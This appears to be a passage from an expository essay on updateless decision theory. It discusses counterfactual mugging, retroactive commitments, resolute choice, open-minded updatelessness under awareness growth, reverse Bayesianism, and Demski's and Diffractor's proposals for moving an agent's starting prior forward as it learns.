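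Armstrong starts from the self-modification argument, which he accepts. He calls the causal agent's version of the change "clunky" because it depends on whether Omega made its prediction before or after the agent changed itself. He then considers an agent that recognises non-causal correlations, as Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory does, but somehow still chooses acts the way a causal agent does. This agent would immediately change itself into one that takes one box in every Newcomb problem, even those where Omega has already made its prediction.

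Next, he supposes that Omega surprises this agent with a counterfactual mugging. If the agent had thought about the problem in advance, it would have become the kind of agent that pays. But it is hearing of the game for the first time, along with the news that the coin landed tails. There may be arguments from symmetry or from some ideal of rationality for handing over $100, but Armstrong says that there is no argument from profit, as there was in Newcomb's problem. The agent was lucky enough to learn the result before it had bound itself, and he sees no reason for it to undo its luck. (He says the same of facts that an agent could check by simple arithmetic.)

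An agent that wants to avoid this position can bind itself early, and Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to do so, but it can't bind itself before it exists. He imagines Omega telling an agent that there was a 50 per cent chance that someone with very different values would have been born in its place. The agent might have wanted a deal in which whichever of them came to exist would do something for the other's values. But only an existing agent can make such a deal, and from its first moment it has already escaped the loss that the deal would insure against. Armstrong therefore says that insurance against never having existed always arrives too late.

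Armstrong allows three exceptions. First, someone might have simulated both possible agents before either existed and let the simulations negotiate. The deal would benefit the simulations but not the real agent, though an agent that can't tell which it is may find it worthwhile to agree. Second, the agent may also benefit from keeping the bargain if a large network of agents has committed to it and will enforce it on others. The third exception depends on modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as our own. If there are worlds in which the agent never existed, and it cares what happens in them, it has something to gain from a deal with their inhabitants. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, meaning a bargain between parties who can't interact and who each act on a prediction of the other. He sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part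 of our own world that we can't affect.

In each exception, the agent stands to gain according to its present beliefs, so it doesn't have to ignore what it knows. Armstrong adds that an updateless agent that had never accepted the bargain would have no reason to change its mind, since it would gain nothing by doing so. He also says that people aren't ideal updateless agents, so neither they nor the agents they build need to accept it.

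The problem with this argument is that profit depends on which probabilities we use to calculate it. When Armstrong says that there is no profit in paying, he is using the agent's beliefs after it has heard "tails". An agent that starts earlier would use beliefs that leave the result open, and the dispute is about whether it should. The same applies to an agent that takes its own existence for granted, since it assigns no probability to not existing.

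The fact that an agent which refuses will never want to change its mind doesn't settle much either, because a bad theory can also tell an agent to keep following it. Arbital gives the example of a theory that tells an agent always to choose the option that comes first in alphabetical order. An agent following this theory would choose alphabetical decision theory over causal decision theory, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal".

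But the reply only shows that Armstrong has not refuted the earlier start. It doesn't give his agent a reason to pay that the agent could accept given its current beliefs. The self-modification argument does give an updateful agent such a reason, as long as the agent considers it before learning the bad news. That makes the argument much harder to dismiss than an appeal to what the agent would have wanted before it existed. The argument is less helpful to someone who wants retroactive commitments from birth, because if Armstrong is right, an agent that could have bound itself at its first moment but didn't is not bound by the commitment it failed to make.

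### First credences and earlier plans

Before these theories appeared, philosophers had discussed what an agent should do about plans it can't bind itself to keep, and some of their cases involve no predictor. In one that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She gains 1/2 a unit of utility from the first piece, 1/4 from the second, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the others, accepting any single piece leaves her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first 100 pieces and stop.

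Arntzenius and his co-authors blame the result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on the theory that guides her choices. Meacham rejects this defence because an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Her success in that problem wouldn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one, particularly since other theories avoid the disaster.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory is a formal version of starting at the agent's first moment, if we take its "initial" credences literally as the first the agent ever had. Meacham prefers ur-priors, but the literal reading appeals to anyone who wants to judge an agent by beliefs it really held.

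An agent may not remember its first credences, and Meacham offers a second version of the rule that doesn't require it to. The value of a strategy CS is now:

Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here cr(icᵢ) is the agent's current credence that its initial credences were icᵢ, and u is its current utility function. The agent calculates the strategy's expected utility under each set of credences it might have started with, then averages the results. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that it started by giving heads a probability of 0.5 or of 0.001. Paying in counterfactual mugging is worth $4,950 under the first and −$89.90 under the second, so the average is $2,430.05 and the agent pays.

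Cohesive decision theory makes commitments fully retroactive. Meacham notes that it doesn't require the agent to have planned anything, to have foreseen the problem, or to have any willpower. The theories of Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, by contrast, give weight to plans the agent actually made.

McClennen contrasted his theory, resolute choice, with two other ways of handling a series of decisions. A myopic agent makes each decision without considering what it will do later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it expects to carry out. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and keeps to it because it has adopted it. Before a counterfactual mugging, the sophisticated agent expects that it would refuse to pay if the coin landed tails, so it tries to buy a contract that would bind it to pay. The resolute agent decides to pay if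 the coin lands tails and saves the cost of the contract.

Gauthier reached a related position from the theory of cooperation. McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (published online in 2009), summarises Gauthier's conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even where another course of action would bring the agent more utility. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, called McClennen's book on dynamic choice "groundbreaking". Both tried to show that keeping to a plan or a bargain can be rational in itself, without the agent first changing its options or preferences.

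Resolute choice may not support all the commitments that updateless theories do. One of McClennen's arguments for it is that the earlier and later selves both do better if the later self keeps to the plan. This fits Parfit's hitchhiker, who reaches town only because the driver foresaw that the hitchhiker would pay. It doesn't obviously fit counterfactual mugging, where the self that hears "tails" is $100 worse off for having planned to pay, and the benefit would have gone to a self that never existed. A resolute agent could still pay because the plan was best when the agent made it, but this would need a different argument for being resolute.

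Derek Parfit objected to the general idea in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier. He used examples to argue that it isn't always rational to act on a disposition, even if it was rational to acquire it. This is close to Schwarz's doubt about automata. The benefit of having a disposition can come entirely from how other people react to it, and by the time the agent has to act, the agent may already have received that benefit or lost the chance to get it.

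Meacham's rule has its own problem when an agent can't trust itself to follow the best strategy. He describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. Under cohesive decision theory, she should go because the best strategy is to go and not drink, whereas a sophisticated agent would stay at home because she expects to give in.

The two approaches also differ over situations the agent never thought about. A resolute agent can keep only to plans it made, so resolve gives it no guidance when something unplanned happens. Meacham's comprehensive strategies do cover such situations, but ranking the strategies by the agent's first credences requires those credences to cover possibilities the agent may not yet have been able to imagine.

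## Keeping the start but revising its prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a way to handle possibilities that an agent's first credences don't cover. The agent keeps its early starting point but can change the prior it uses there. When a new possibility occurs to the agent, it asks what prior it should have had at the start, had it been aware of that possibility, and follows the policy that is best according to that prior. They aim to keep advanced AI systems from making catastrophic commitments because of something the systems had overlooked.

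### Awareness and evidence

Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility that one's prior left out. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. So an agent may be unaware of a possibility because she lacks the concept, as early industrialists lacked the concept of a global greenhouse effect, or just because she hasn't thought of it.

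Gaining awareness is different from gaining evidence. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives the example of guessing a friend's politics. Your credences are 3/12 that Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. If you learn that she isn't a conservative, conditioning gives 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. But if you learn nothing about Jan and only pick up the concept of a leftist, you can't get a credence that she is one by conditioning, because you had no credence in that proposition before.

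*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) splits learning a previously unconsidered fact into two changes. You first become aware of the proposition, and then you condition on it. An open-minded agent makes only the first change to the prior it uses to rank policies.

Macé and colleagues contrast this agent with a closed-minded one, which ignores awareness growth and keeps its old plan. The closed-minded agent is dynamically consistent, but its plan may leave out something important. The plan may even become impossible to follow, as when a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned. She could then switch to the closest legal plan, or be open-minded only in such cases.

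An open-minded agent can't undo what it has already done, so it chooses among the policies that fit its past actions. It ranks them from the state of knowledge in which it decided to become updateless, which Macé and colleagues call time 0. Suppose it first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails. It adds the game to its prior, gives heads a probability of one half, and pays. It doesn't use the coin's result to rank policies, even though it learned of the result and the game at the same time.

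### A game of Chicken

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare, which means driving on. In their version, one driver is a predictor that knows how the other driver, Alice, would respond to each of its moves. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before she chooses hers. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

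If Alice's policy is to swerve when dared, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. She should therefore always dare, although swerving would be better if the predictor had already dared.

Some predictors may dare no matter what Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call these "crazy", and they also use the word for a predictor that wrongly expected Alice to swerve. They think similar cases are more plausible in bargaining, where the other party may have committed to a standard of fairness that the agent has never considered. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice's two main policies compare as follows.

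| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve only if dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Always daring is better if p is below 1/10, and Alice should swerve when dared if p is above 1/10.

This is still an updateless calculation. Suppose p is 5 per cent, so always daring is worth −0.5. If the predictor dares, Alice can infer that it is crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. She still dares and gets −10, although swerving would have given her −1. An updateful Alice would swerve here whatever p was, so every normal predictor would dare her.

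### When the possibility comes to mind late

Now suppose that Alice starts the game without having thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might do so regardless of her policy. (She might think of other explanations, such as her eyes deceiving her, but Macé and colleagues leave these out.)

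Alice's policy now has to cover three situations: the predictor swerves, it dares and she hasn't thought of crazy predictors, or it dares and she has. A closed-minded Alice dares in all three. An open-minded Alice dares in the first two, but in the third she asks what value of p she should have started with. If her answer is one half, daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

This saves her from a crash if the predictor is crazy, but a normal predictor can take advantage of it. It can foresee that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, it would have swerved and she would have got 0.

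Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this way if, for some priors and some type of adversary, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policies the agent then considers best do worse against that adversary than those it considered best before. Both comparisons use the agent's new prior. Alice meets the definition when her revised p is above 1/10, because against a normal predictor her new policy gets −1 and her old one would have got 0.

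### Optimal or unexploitable

The open-minded agent described so far is ex-ante optimal, meaning it always follows the available policy that is best from time 0 under its revised prior. Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version, which revises its policy in the same way unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

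If Alice's revised p is above 1/10, she can't be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. Ex-ante optimality requires her to swerve when she is dared and thinking of crazy predictors, while avoiding exploitation requires her to dare. By changing her policy from daring to swerving, she loses 1 if the predictor is normal and gains 9 if it is crazy, so the change is worth making when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which is when p exceeds 1/10. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can bring something to an agent's mind that changes its policy in the adversary's favour, and the change leaves the agent worse off in worlds with that adversary but better off overall across the worlds it considers possible.

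Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the other version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior and wants the policy that was best from the start, she has to accept that normal predictors will sometimes exploit her. The other version can also hurt her in practice. Whenever a crazy predictor dares her, she becomes aware of such predictors, and an unexploitable Alice will then crash while following a policy she herself rates as worse.

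Their case is also stronger because Alice would lose just as much to normal predictors if she had been fully aware from the start. With the same p, she would have planned to swerve when dared, and a normal predictor would have dared her.

This reply is weaker if an adversary can choose what Alice becomes aware of. A rival that wants her to swerve has a reason to make her think of crazy predictors, but no reason to mention onlookers who might reward her for standing firm. Her revised prior would then be reasonable, but only over the possibilities her rival had selected. She might have kept daring if she had been aware of everything relevant. The value of ex-ante optimality by her revised prior therefore depends on which possibilities that prior covers.

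### The prior one should have had

Macé and colleagues don't say how an agent should set its revised prior, but they suggest it could have general principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities and reapply them each time the set grows. Their simplest example is the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability. Alice would then put p at 1/2 and swerve, though they call this example unrealistic.

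Indifference also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Pettigrew imagines giving probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then discovering that there are two kinds of liberal. It might be reasonable to then give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which would raise the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Similarly, if Alice thinks of ten kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind, indifference sets p to 1/11, and she dares.

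Macé and colleagues also describe a more realistic method. Alice could consider which evolutionary processes might have shaped the predictor's reasoning and which strategies each process tends to produce. She would weight each process by her prior credence in it, so this method needs a prior too.

Economists have a well-known proposal for relating new probabilities to old ones. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced reverse Bayesianism in 2013. It says that when an agent becomes aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. For any incompatible propositions A and B that the agent was already aware of, and to which it gave some probability:

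P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities before its awareness grew and P⁺ for those afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who thinks noisy new neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones. If she then realises that her landlord might sell the flat, it seems reasonable for her to keep that ratio. Defenders of the rule see it as the counterpart of conditioning, which also preserves beliefs that the new information doesn't affect.

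The rule fails in other cases. Pettigrew discusses one from Anna Mahtani, in which you are staying with your friend Bob and hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 1/2 that the singer is the landlord and 1/2 that it is Bob. You know that Bob is a tenant, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. Under the rule, "landlord" must stay as probable as both "Bob" and "tenant", so "Bob" and "tenant" must stay equally probable. That leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant, which seems wrong.

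Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility affects how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. You had not thought of this possibility, and it makes an affair less likely relative to their just being good friends.

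A defender of the rule could say that becoming aware of the party leaves the ratios alone, and that a separate piece of learning then changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents a formal model that allows for such a second step, though it grants that becoming aware can itself provide information in many cases. Steele and Stefánsson reject the two-step account of their examples because nothing seems to prompt the second step. They allow that reverse Bayesianism may hold in the narrower settings for which economists developed it.

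Even if reverse Bayesianism were always correct, it wouldn't determine Alice's choice of p. She began by giving normal predictors a probability of 1, with no other type to compare them with, so any value of p satisfies the rule. A betting argument that Pettigrew uses shows only that p should be above zero. If Alice stays certain that the predictor is normal, she will pay £1 for a bet that returns £1 if it is normal and nothing otherwise, so she risks losing money with no chance of a gain.

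The size of p could instead depend on how much probability the agent had reserved for hypotheses it hadn't thought of. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn include such a reserve, called a catch-all, in some versions of their open-minded Bayesianism (the source of Macé and colleagues' term "open-minded"). Each new hypothesis gets its prior probability from the catch-all. If Alice had reserved 5 per cent, she couldn't set p higher than that and would keep daring. But she would have had to choose the size of the reserve without knowing what it was for, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all for everything an agent is unaware of is useful in modelling its reasoning.

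Pettigrew doubts that there are strict rules for how an agent should change its credences when it becomes aware of new possibilities. He applies six arguments for conditioning on evidence to this kind of awareness growth. Depending on the argument, they allow any new credences, constrain them weakly, or require the agent to keep all its old ones. He thinks that old credences guide an agent only as long as it still sees the world through them. Awareness growth often makes an agent stop doing so, typically when it realises that it would have set its credences differently had it known of the new possibility from the start. It may then choose new credences, usually only on a small range of topics. For example, learning that Jan might be a leftist gives an agent no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos remain.

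This is close to what an open-minded agent does, but it describes the prior the agent would have had, whereas Macé and colleagues need the prior it should have had. If Pettigrew is right, Alice might reasonably choose a p of 0.05 or 0.2, and under open-minded updatelessness she should dare in one case and swerve in the other. People who believe there is only one rational response to any body of evidence can avoid this problem if they can say what that response is.

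Macé and colleagues also want an agent to revise its prior when it discovers better principles for setting priors. One of them repeats this in a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024). In his later entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), Demski broadens the term to cover theories that allow some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence.

### Why reconstructed priors are suspect

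When someone works out a prior after the fact, what has happened since may influence it heavily. Sterkenburg and de Heide study this problem for ordinary Bayesians who add hypotheses as they go, in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021; also a chapter of de Heide's thesis, *Bayesian learning*, 2021). They point out that an agent free to choose a new hypothesis's prior can give the hypothesis any final probability it likes, by picking that probability first and working backwards to the prior that produces it, provided the hypothesis didn't rule out what happened.

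The prior may even look modest. Suppose you toss a coin ten times and then think of the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce the sequence you saw. If your other hypotheses gave that sequence a probability of 1/1,024, the new one needs a prior of only 1/1,025 to end up with a probability of one half. Critics of the practice call it double counting, because the evidence first suggests the hypothesis and then confirms it. Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to assume that a new hypothesis would have predicted past evidence exactly as well as the agent did. Past evidence then can't favour the new hypothesis, and only later evidence can support it.

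An open-minded updateless agent doesn't have this problem in the same form, since it ranks policies by the prior and never multiplies that prior by how well each hypothesis fits the evidence. But its choice of prior matters more. An ordinary Bayesian who gives a true hypothesis a poor prior will still predict well in the long run, as long as new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. But Alice's decision depends on p itself, and seeing the predictor dare doesn't correct p.

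Seeing the dare may well affect the p she chooses, though. If she settles on 0.3 because crazy predictors now seem quite likely, she has implicitly conditioned on the dare and lost part of the benefit of being updateless. She should ask how much weight she would have given to crazy predictors had they occurred to her before the game. That is hard to answer honestly, because the dare is the only reason she is thinking about them.

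A newly imagined possibility can also overturn a commitment when the agent has learned nothing about the world. Take the earlier example in which a box might hold Omega or No-mega, which rewards agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose an agent that has never thought of No-mega meets Omega, hears that the coin fell tails, and is about to pay when it imagines that the box could have held No-mega instead. If it decides that the prior probability of this should have been 40 per cent, the figure used earlier, it refuses. At 30 per cent, paying is worth $3,465 and refusing $3,000, so it pays. Even though No-mega isn't there, the agent pays if the probability it has just made up is below about 33 per cent and refuses if it is above.

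The objection doesn't show that closed-mindedness is better. The closed-minded agent in this example gives No-mega zero weight only because it didn't think of No-mega in time. An open-minded agent can correct such oversights, but how well it does so depends on a method for setting priors that nobody has yet supplied.

### When to close one's mind

An open-minded agent may later decide to bind itself to a fixed policy and ignore any further growth in its awareness. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do this only for one or more of three reasons. Staying open-minded may take more computing power. The agent may also expect that it could lead to beliefs or preferences the agent doesn't now endorse. Finally, others may respond differently to a closed-minded agent, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

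Their model can't be used to determine exactly when these reasons are strong enough, because it doesn't include the agent's beliefs about what it might later become aware of. Steele and Stefánsson note that an agent can expect its awareness to grow but can't plan for a particular new possibility, since thinking of it would already make the agent aware of it. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) cites three later papers, one by Karni and Vierø and two by Vierø alone, that extend reverse Bayesianism to agents that know they may be unaware of something.

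Alice's case shows why the decision is risky. Before the game, she thinks every predictor is normal and daring will always get her 0. If she suspects a later thought might make her swerve, she has a reason to close her mind at once. She would have even more reason in a commitment race, where each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has done. But if crazy predictors then occurred to her and she put p at one half, she would judge that closing her mind had lowered her expected result from −1 to −5. She would have made the decision using the same incomplete prior that open-mindedness was meant to let her revise.

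## Moving the start forward as the agent learns

An open-minded agent may change its prior when it thinks of something new, but it never updates that prior on ordinary evidence, however old. Under other proposals, the agent eventually updates its prior on ordinary evidence too. It still ranks policies without using what it has just learned, so it can pay in counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't ignore what it learned forever.

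In his August 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski argues for moving the start forward as the agent learns.

### One coin, every week

The case begins as an ordinary counterfactual mugging. The coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the agent's behaviour after tails and given the agent $10,000 for each week the simulated agent paid.

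An agent with a fixed start pays every time. Its prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so by that prior the hundredth payment is worth $4,950, just as the first was. Demski assumes that the agent can afford $100 a week, values each dollar equally, and discounts later money enough to keep the total finite. After two years the agent has paid $10,400, and it will never get anything back.

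Demski expects that many readers who would pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week. For readers who don't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, so that the agent pays for the sake of a case that was never mathematically possible.

Not everyone shares Demski's unease about the repeated game. One commenter thought UDT handled it well, and another compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The comparison seems right, because judged from before the toss, paying $100 a week on tails in return for $10,000 a week on heads is one bargain, and splitting it into visits doesn't make it worse. The game shows how long an updateless agent can leave a fact unused, but someone who accepts the first payment needs a further reason to object to the rest. Demski admits that the repeated game mostly persuades people who already agree with him, and thinks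 his Lizard World example, which concerns an agent with a poor prior, is more persuasive.

His underlying complaint is that a real agent, unlike one in a textbook problem, has to find out what problem it is facing, so it needs a broad prior that gives weight to many possible worlds. If it always ranks its policies by that prior, it may learn which world it is in and still act for the benefit of the other worlds.

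### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might meet. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would have if it updated on everything it had observed by time n. An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if:

for every n, there is a time after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ

This covers n = 0, so the agent must eventually act as UDT would with its original prior. It must also eventually act as UDT would starting from P₁, from P₂, and so on. An agent can do all this only if UDT eventually makes the same decisions from each of these priors.

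An agent satisfies Eventual Learning if:

at each time t, it follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit

Here f(t) is the cutoff for the evidence the agent uses to rank its policies at time t. Under Eventual Learning the agent permanently abandons each old prior, while under Learning-UDT it must keep agreeing with the original one, so that prior must be chosen to let it respond to evidence.

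The weekly game separates the two conditions. The agent should pay every week according to P₀, but never according to P₁, which includes the news that the coin fell tails. No decision can satisfy both, so no agent can meet Learning-UDT in this game. Someone who wants to keep that condition has to rule the game out by choosing a prior that limits how far the agent's acts in one possible course of events can keep affecting another.

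An agent can meet Eventual Learning here, but it will then stop paying at some point. Suppose it ranks its policies by the beliefs it would have held 52 weeks earlier. It pays for the first 52 weeks, at a total cost of $5,200, and then refuses. Judged from before the toss, this policy is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 without discounting. If Omega instead tosses a fresh coin each week, the same agent pays every time, because its year-old beliefs never include the latest toss. This is roughly the agent Demski hopes for, one that learns to pay on independent coins without paying forever on a single coin.

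The 52-week delay is only an example, and Demski gives no way of choosing a better one. Eventual Learning even permits f(t) = t, which makes the agent entirely updateful. Demski says that such an agent also satisfies Learning-UDT, but under the definition above it does so only where its older priors come to agree with its newest.

He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and he doesn't insist that a rational agent must satisfy it. He leaves open whether some rich prior would let an agent follow classic UDT, learn from experience, and still pay in ordinary counterfactual muggings.

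A reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* later argued that an agent cannot both learn and be perfectly updateless. The reviewer would have an agent keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent would presumably keep paying when the outcome depends on a coin flip, but eventually stop paying when it depends on a digit of pi. A commenter on the essay had a similar but stronger intuition, and leaned towards never paying in the pi case.

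### A bargain between heads and tails

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, who also work on these theories, suggested to Demski that an agent might treat its possible worlds as parties to a bargain. In Nash bargaining, a standard model from game theory, each party has a fallback, which it gets if there is no agreement. The parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over those fallbacks. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero, so an agreement can't sacrifice one party completely to enrich another.

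Demski applies this to a short version of the weekly game. The agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times. The bargainers are the agent's two possible selves, one after heads and one after tails. He sets both fallbacks at $0, so the agent maximises the product of the amounts the two selves end up with. The last column shows the ordinary average for comparison.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product | Average wealth |
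|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

An agent that maximises the average pays all five times and is left with nothing after tails. An agent that maximises the product pays twice, because 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000 is the largest figure in that column.

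We can describe the bargaining agent as one with a fixed but unusual prior. Each payment costs $100 in the tails world and adds $10,000 in the heads world, so an agent that weighs the two worlds by fixed probabilities wants to pay either always or never, unless it assigns heads a probability of exactly 1/101. It is then indifferent, and the bargain determines when it stops paying. Demski concludes more generally that bargaining may give the two sides of a fair coin unequal weights.

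The number of payments depends on how much money the agent has. With $1,000 it would pay all five times, since 51,000 × 500 = 25,500,000 is larger than the product for any smaller number of payments. If Omega kept asking, the agent would stop once about half of its money was gone.

The fallback of $0 matters even more, and it is hard to justify. If the two selves reach no agreement, the one that meets Omega after tails can refuse to pay and keep its $500. If the fallback is $500 for both, n payments give the heads self a gain of $10,000n and the tails self a loss of $100n, so the tails self has no reason to accept any deal. Demski recognises that the self that profits from the mugging has nothing to offer the one that pays for it. He asks the reader to imagine the payments as part of some larger agreement, which he doesn't describe.

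Demski's follow-up, *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), turns the idea into a definite proposal and changes the fallback. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and follows this rule:

choose the policy π that maximises Πᵢ (Eᵢ[U | π] − Eᵢ[U | π₀])

Here Eᵢ is expected utility if hypothesis i is true, and π₀ is the policy an updateful agent would follow. Evidence enters through π₀, since a hypothesis gets more control over the fallback as it becomes more probable. Each hypothesis should then do at least as well as it would have done if the agent had simply updated. (A commenter noticed that two losses multiplied together make a positive number, so the rule also has to exclude policies that leave hypotheses worse off.)

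His example is a machine built to learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies. Each possibility has a probability of one half, and the machine will quickly find out which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, making whatever humans turn out to value is worth (100 + 90)/2 = 95. Always making rainbows is worth only 50, so a machine using UDT makes what humans turn out to value, as its builders hoped.

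Demski then supposes that, under each hypothesis, outcomes in the other possible world count just as much. Always making rainbows now scores 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they don't, for an average of 100. Making whatever humans value still averages 95. The UDT machine therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that humans value puppies. Under the new rule it doesn't, because any extra rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis's score below its fallback of 90.

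One commenter replied that if both worlds matter equally under both hypotheses, the machine should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that it should if the fifty-fifty split describes what we want. But if the split describes our uncertainty about what we want, he thinks always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe whenever we actually wanted puppies.

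The new rule is stricter than the table when applied to the mugging. The updateful fallback is to refuse. If the hypotheses are "heads" and "tails", any payment is a loss under tails compared with refusing, so the agent won't pay even once. It does pay in the symmetric version, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, because paying then gains $9,900 under each hypothesis. It would also pay in the original game if it treated "Omega tossed a fair coin" as a single hypothesis, under which paying gains $4,950 on average. So the agent's behaviour depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. Demski suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities to reduce this dependence, but the agent still wouldn't pay here, because paying is a loss under tails at any weight.

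He acknowledges another limit. If every policy that helps under one hypothesis hurts under another, the product is never above zero, so the rule can't rank a good policy above the fallback. A very broad prior will contain many such pairs of hypotheses.

### Asking the latest self that could still commit

The start can also move forward by a different amount for each effect of a choice. *UDT1.01*, which Diffractor began posting on the Alignment Forum in March 2024, uses this approach.

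The series calls an observation plannable if the agent can work out in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if it can't or didn't. If every observation were plannable and the agent began with a complete account of what its acts affect, its earliest self could decide everything in advance. But an agent may discover only after long thought that its choice affects what happens elsewhere. Its earlier and later selves then disagree about the effects of the same act, and it has to decide whose opinion to use.

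Waiting has a general advantage. If E₀ stands for the agent's expectations now and E₁ for those it will have later, then:

E₀[maxₐ E₁(U | a)] ≥ maxₐ E₀[E₁(U | a)]

The left side is what the agent now expects to get if it lets its later self choose the act, and the right side is what it expects to get if it chooses it now. The later self can use what it has learned, so letting it choose should do at least as well.

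Suppose an agent hears of Omega's offer on Monday, examines the coin on Tuesday, and learns on Wednesday that it landed tails. Omega's forecast takes the examination into account. On Tuesday the agent discovers that the coin is weighted and had only a 0.5 per cent chance of landing heads, a possibility the agent hadn't planned for.

| Whose beliefs the agent uses | Chance of heads | Value of a policy of paying |
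|---|---|---|
| Monday's | 50% | +$4,950 |
| Tuesday's | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| Wednesday's | 0% | −$100 |

Monday's self would have been glad to leave the decision to Tuesday's self. If it had thought the coin equally likely to be weighted this heavily towards heads or tails, committing on Monday to pay would have been worth $4,950. Waiting would have been worth $4,974.75, because the agent could refuse to pay if the examination showed that the coin was weighted against it.

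Diffractor therefore has the agent use the beliefs of its most recent self that could still have made the commitment and had not yet seen its effects. Which self that is depends on the effect:

- For causal effects, which lie in the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For retrocausal effects, in which someone's earlier act depended on a forecast of this one, it uses the beliefs of the past self that stood to be affected. In Parfit's hitchhiker, this is the traveller in the desert before the driver has decided whether to stop.
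- For acausal effects, which fall in courses of events that didn't come about, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't know which way things would go. In the example, this is Tuesday's.

Any earlier self would have preferred to gather more information and commit later, as Monday's self did. A later self, such as Wednesday's, sees the result as settled and sees nothing to gain from committing, and the earlier selves that could have bound it would not have wanted it to reason that way. The agent can't consult its future selves because it doesn't yet have their beliefs. It also can't defer to selves in other courses of events, because they never had the power to bind it and it may be impossible to work out what one of them would believe if, for example, the digits of pi were different.

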